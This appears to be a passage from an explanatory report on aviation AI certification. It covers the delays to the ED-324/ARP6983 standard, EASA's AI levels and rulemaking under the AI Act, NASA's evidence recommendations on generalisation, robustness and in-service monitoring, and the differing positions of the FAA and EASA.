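By April 2026, the target had moved to the third quarter. EUROCAE's *Broadcast #24* (2026) said the committee had worked intensively to resolve all the "non-concurrence" comments, and the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) repeated the new target in June. The committee missed that target too, and on 27 October 2026 its EUROCAE web page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. EUROCAE seems to round such dates to the end of a period, since the page gives 31 December 2024 for a taxonomy that came out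 on 12 December.

The supporting documents have been delayed further. The committee had planned to publish its worked examples in the second quarter of 2026 but now expects them by the end of June 2027. Even if the standard appears on time, applicants may have to use it for six months without the examples. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due by the same date. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard.

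### EASA's three levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have over decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person, who still decides, as pilots do with the cruise-level adviser. At Level 2, the system makes decisions or acts by itself under human oversight. A network that steered an aircraft along a runway while the pilots supervised would probably belong here. Level 3, advanced automation, covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention in real time. (There is also a Level 0, for automation that has no link to decisions.)

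These levels are separate from development assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A runway-overrun warning is only Level 1, but a missed warning could contribute to an accident. A small drone that surveys empty fields by itself could be Level 3 and still do little damage if it crashed. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it also considers safety impact when adjusting the assurance requirements.

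EASA set out its expectations for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024 in the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the guidance allows only supervised learning carried out before deployment, and that no constituent may include an item at IDAL A or B. Applicants can't claim a lower level just because the learned part is a small piece of a larger system. EASA intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

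The concept papers are guidance, not law, but EASA has already used them on real projects. According to its *AI Roadmap 2.0*, EASA does this through special conditions, which set requirements for a design that existing rules do not adequately cover.

### From the AI Act to aviation rules

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI in Chapter III, Section 2. They cover subjects such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation regulation, and EASA is turning the requirements into aviation rules.

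EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that should maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it applies to supervised and unsupervised learning. This makes it broader than the first issue of ED-324, so an applicant using an unsupervised model, such as an autoencoder, could have a rule to follow but no matching industry standard.

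The first proposal is generic, so a second has to connect it to the rules for particular activities. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, from aircraft design to drone operations and air traffic controllers' licences. The agency starts with the areas named in Article 108 and then moves on to others, such as aerodromes.

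EASA had planned the second proposal for 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that the proposal was still to come. The comment period on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had yet to publish its responses.

### Reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3

EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. At Level 3, the person responsible may supervise from a distance or not be present at all.

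A regulator assessing an agent trained by reinforcement learning would have to examine the simulator and the reward, since there are no labelled examples to inspect.

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as facts and rules that people can read, such as "if the engine has failed and a runway is within gliding range, land there". Engineers can trace each rule to a requirement, which they cannot do with a neural network's weights. It is harder to check how the rules interact. A system with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs that might conflict, and conflicts can also involve three or more rules.

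The third issue shows what EASA wants its guidance to cover, but it does not itself create an approval route. The rules in NPA 2025-07 are based on the second issue, and EASA plans to extend them to reinforcement learning and other techniques later.

### Objectives aimed at unintended behaviour

Much of EASA's guidance is meant to prevent unintended behaviour or limit its effects. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem. It lists the evidence that NASA researchers considered necessary for certifying frozen, supervised networks.

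ED-324/ARP6983 and the EASA proposal both start from the operational design domain (ODD). In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants where the boundaries of a system's domain lie and what the system should not be used for. Stating a boundary protects an aircraft in flight only if a monitor or a person detects when the aircraft crosses it. A monitor can easily compare airspeed with a limit, but to detect an unfamiliar scene it needs something like the out-of-distribution detectors that researchers tried on TaxiNet.

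The NASA team wants engineers to check that the ODD includes the relevant conditions, with accurate ranges for each. A network's weaknesses can also force changes to the aircraft's operations. If a landing network fails in heavy rain, the operator may have to rule out landing in those conditions, and engineers then have to revise the system's requirements and safety assessment.

The FAA's definition treats any output outside the ODD as unintended. Agogino and colleagues also define a good response outside the ODD as one that still does not violate the requirements on the component's behaviour. For example, a position network could report that it has no valid estimate.

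EASA's guidance calls for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, supported by testing and theory. The NASA team relies on measurement, because nobody can sample every possible input. They recommend comparing performance on training and test data at three stages: during training, on the final model, and on the version that runs in the aircraft. For example, a network might have an error rate of 2 per cent on the training images and 2.6 per cent on the test images, with a permitted gap of one percentage point. If converting the network for the flight computer raises the test error to 3.1 per cent, the gap becomes 1.1 points and the network fails the check. For large vision networks, the two approaches may produce much the same evidence, since the EASA-funded MLEAP project found the theoretical bounds inconclusive for deep networks.

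Robustness is harder to compare because earlier guidelines define it in several ways, as Agogino and colleagues found. Their definition requires a model to maintain its intended behaviour when its input varies within set limits. Robustness need not hold where the correct answer changes. For example, a collision-avoidance network has to switch from advising a left turn to advising a right turn at some point, and near that point a tiny change in the other aircraft's position should change the advice.

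EASA also expects explanations for two audiences. Developers and certifiers need to understand why a model behaves as it does, for instance from a map of the pixels that influenced its answer. Pilots need explanations they can use in the time available, such as an overrun warning that adds "braking weaker than expected" and so gives them something to check. Where nobody can fully explain the model, EASA expects additional safety measures.

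### Recording and monitoring in service

No approval test will find every fault, so EASA wants systems to record data for monitoring their use, updating the safety assessment and investigating accidents. Designers have to decide what to keep. TaxiNet's images contain 216,000 values each. At one byte per value and ten images a second, they would fill about 7.8 gigabytes an hour without compression. Saving images only when a monitor raises an alarm would take far less space but miss any failures the monitor didn't detect.

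EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities suggests asking how applicants will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Agogino and colleagues similarly suggest collecting data in service to confirm that a model performs as the tests predicted.

Suppose a traffic detector missed 2 per cent of aircraft in its approval tests. In 10,000 independent encounters, engineers would expect about 200 misses, give or take 30. A count of 300 would be strong evidence that something had changed. But to count the misses, the operator needs another way of knowing which aircraft were there. Radio broadcasts would reveal many of them, but not the gliders and drones that don't transmit, where the detector is needed most.

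### How much evidence is enough

Agogino and colleagues did not consider how much evidence is enough at each level of criticality, or how to determine the criticality of a learned component. They left the first question to a future revision. An applicant following their list would measure the generalisation gap, for example, but would not know whether a gap of one percentage point is acceptable at DAL C.

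EASA and the standards committee both want effort to be proportionate to risk. The draft standard varies its objectives with the safety effect of a failure. This determines which activities to perform at each level, but not what results are good enough. The NASA team points out that common measures of model performance are hard to relate to safety objectives. For example, an average error per image does not translate directly into a rate of failures per flight hour.

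The applicant and the regulator will therefore still have to agree on thresholds for each project. At levels C and D they can draw on experience with similar functions and on the protection a pilot provides, but there is no comparable experience at levels A and B.

### Process or finished model

Both regulators take part in the committee, but each has reservations about the draft. The FAA wants the draft to focus less on how developers build a model and more on the model they deploy, with evidence for each of its six characteristics.

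The FAA's concern has a sound technical basis. Regulators trust the process for conventional software partly because of its long record, and no process for neural networks has one. The same process can also produce models that behave differently. The identically trained agents varied in whether they depended on a safety filter, and a record of careful training could not have been used to tell which ones did.

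But tests of the finished model can miss faults such as poisoned training data or a score inflated by reusing the test images. Checking for these requires examining how the developers handled the data.

Each regulator already asks for some of both kinds of evidence. Collins's white paper for the FAA described how engineers collected the data and trained the network. EASA asks for performance tests on independent data and prefers applicants to rely on the fixed model rather than the tools that trained it. Applicants who claim credit for the training tools must qualify them by showing that they can be trusted for that purpose.

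The difference would matter most for a model that performs well but whose development is poorly documented. For example, a company might buy a trained network whose original developer kept few records, then test it thoroughly on new data. Under a standard built around the development process, the missing records could block approval. A regulator that focuses on the finished model might accept the tests, but it would have less protection against hidden faults in the training data.

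EASA has reservations about the standard's timing and scope. It needs the standard in time to support the rules it is writing in response to the AI Act. It also wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, to address models and constituents from end to end, and to reflect a wide range of industry practice. The timing and scope requirements conflict because a broad standard takes longer to agree on. EASA's rulemaking plan already includes writing its own generic means of compliance, which can reduce its dependence on the committee.

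### Attempts to align the two regulators

A manufacturer that sells in both markets could have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same component. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn that the cost could stop companies from using machine learning at all. They propose several remedies:

- Finish the joint standard, then have the FAA and EASA each recognise it in their own guidance, as they did with DO-178C.
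- Use the existing US–EU safety agreement to accept each other's findings, and agree on special conditions or issue papers that satisfy both.
- Run joint certification projects, so that differences in interpretation come to light early.
- Publish more detailed interim policy for common uses of AI.

Until then, they advise companies to design learned components in a modular way that can satisfy the stricter requirement from either side.

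Recognising the standard would bring the largest benefit, and the FAA could do so without giving up its objection. It could accept ED-324/ARP6983 as evidence about development and separately require measurements of the six characteristics. Levels A and B would still have to be negotiated individually. Joint projects could start sooner, but PilotEye, which Avidyne submitted to both the FAA and EASA, is only a partial precedent because each agency issued its own document on how to handle the design.

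In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed at their annual safety conference to harmonise approval pathways for advanced aviation technologies and speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems. Their executives will review progress regularly, and the next conference is in June 2027. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, mentions neither ED-324 nor machine learning among the commitments.
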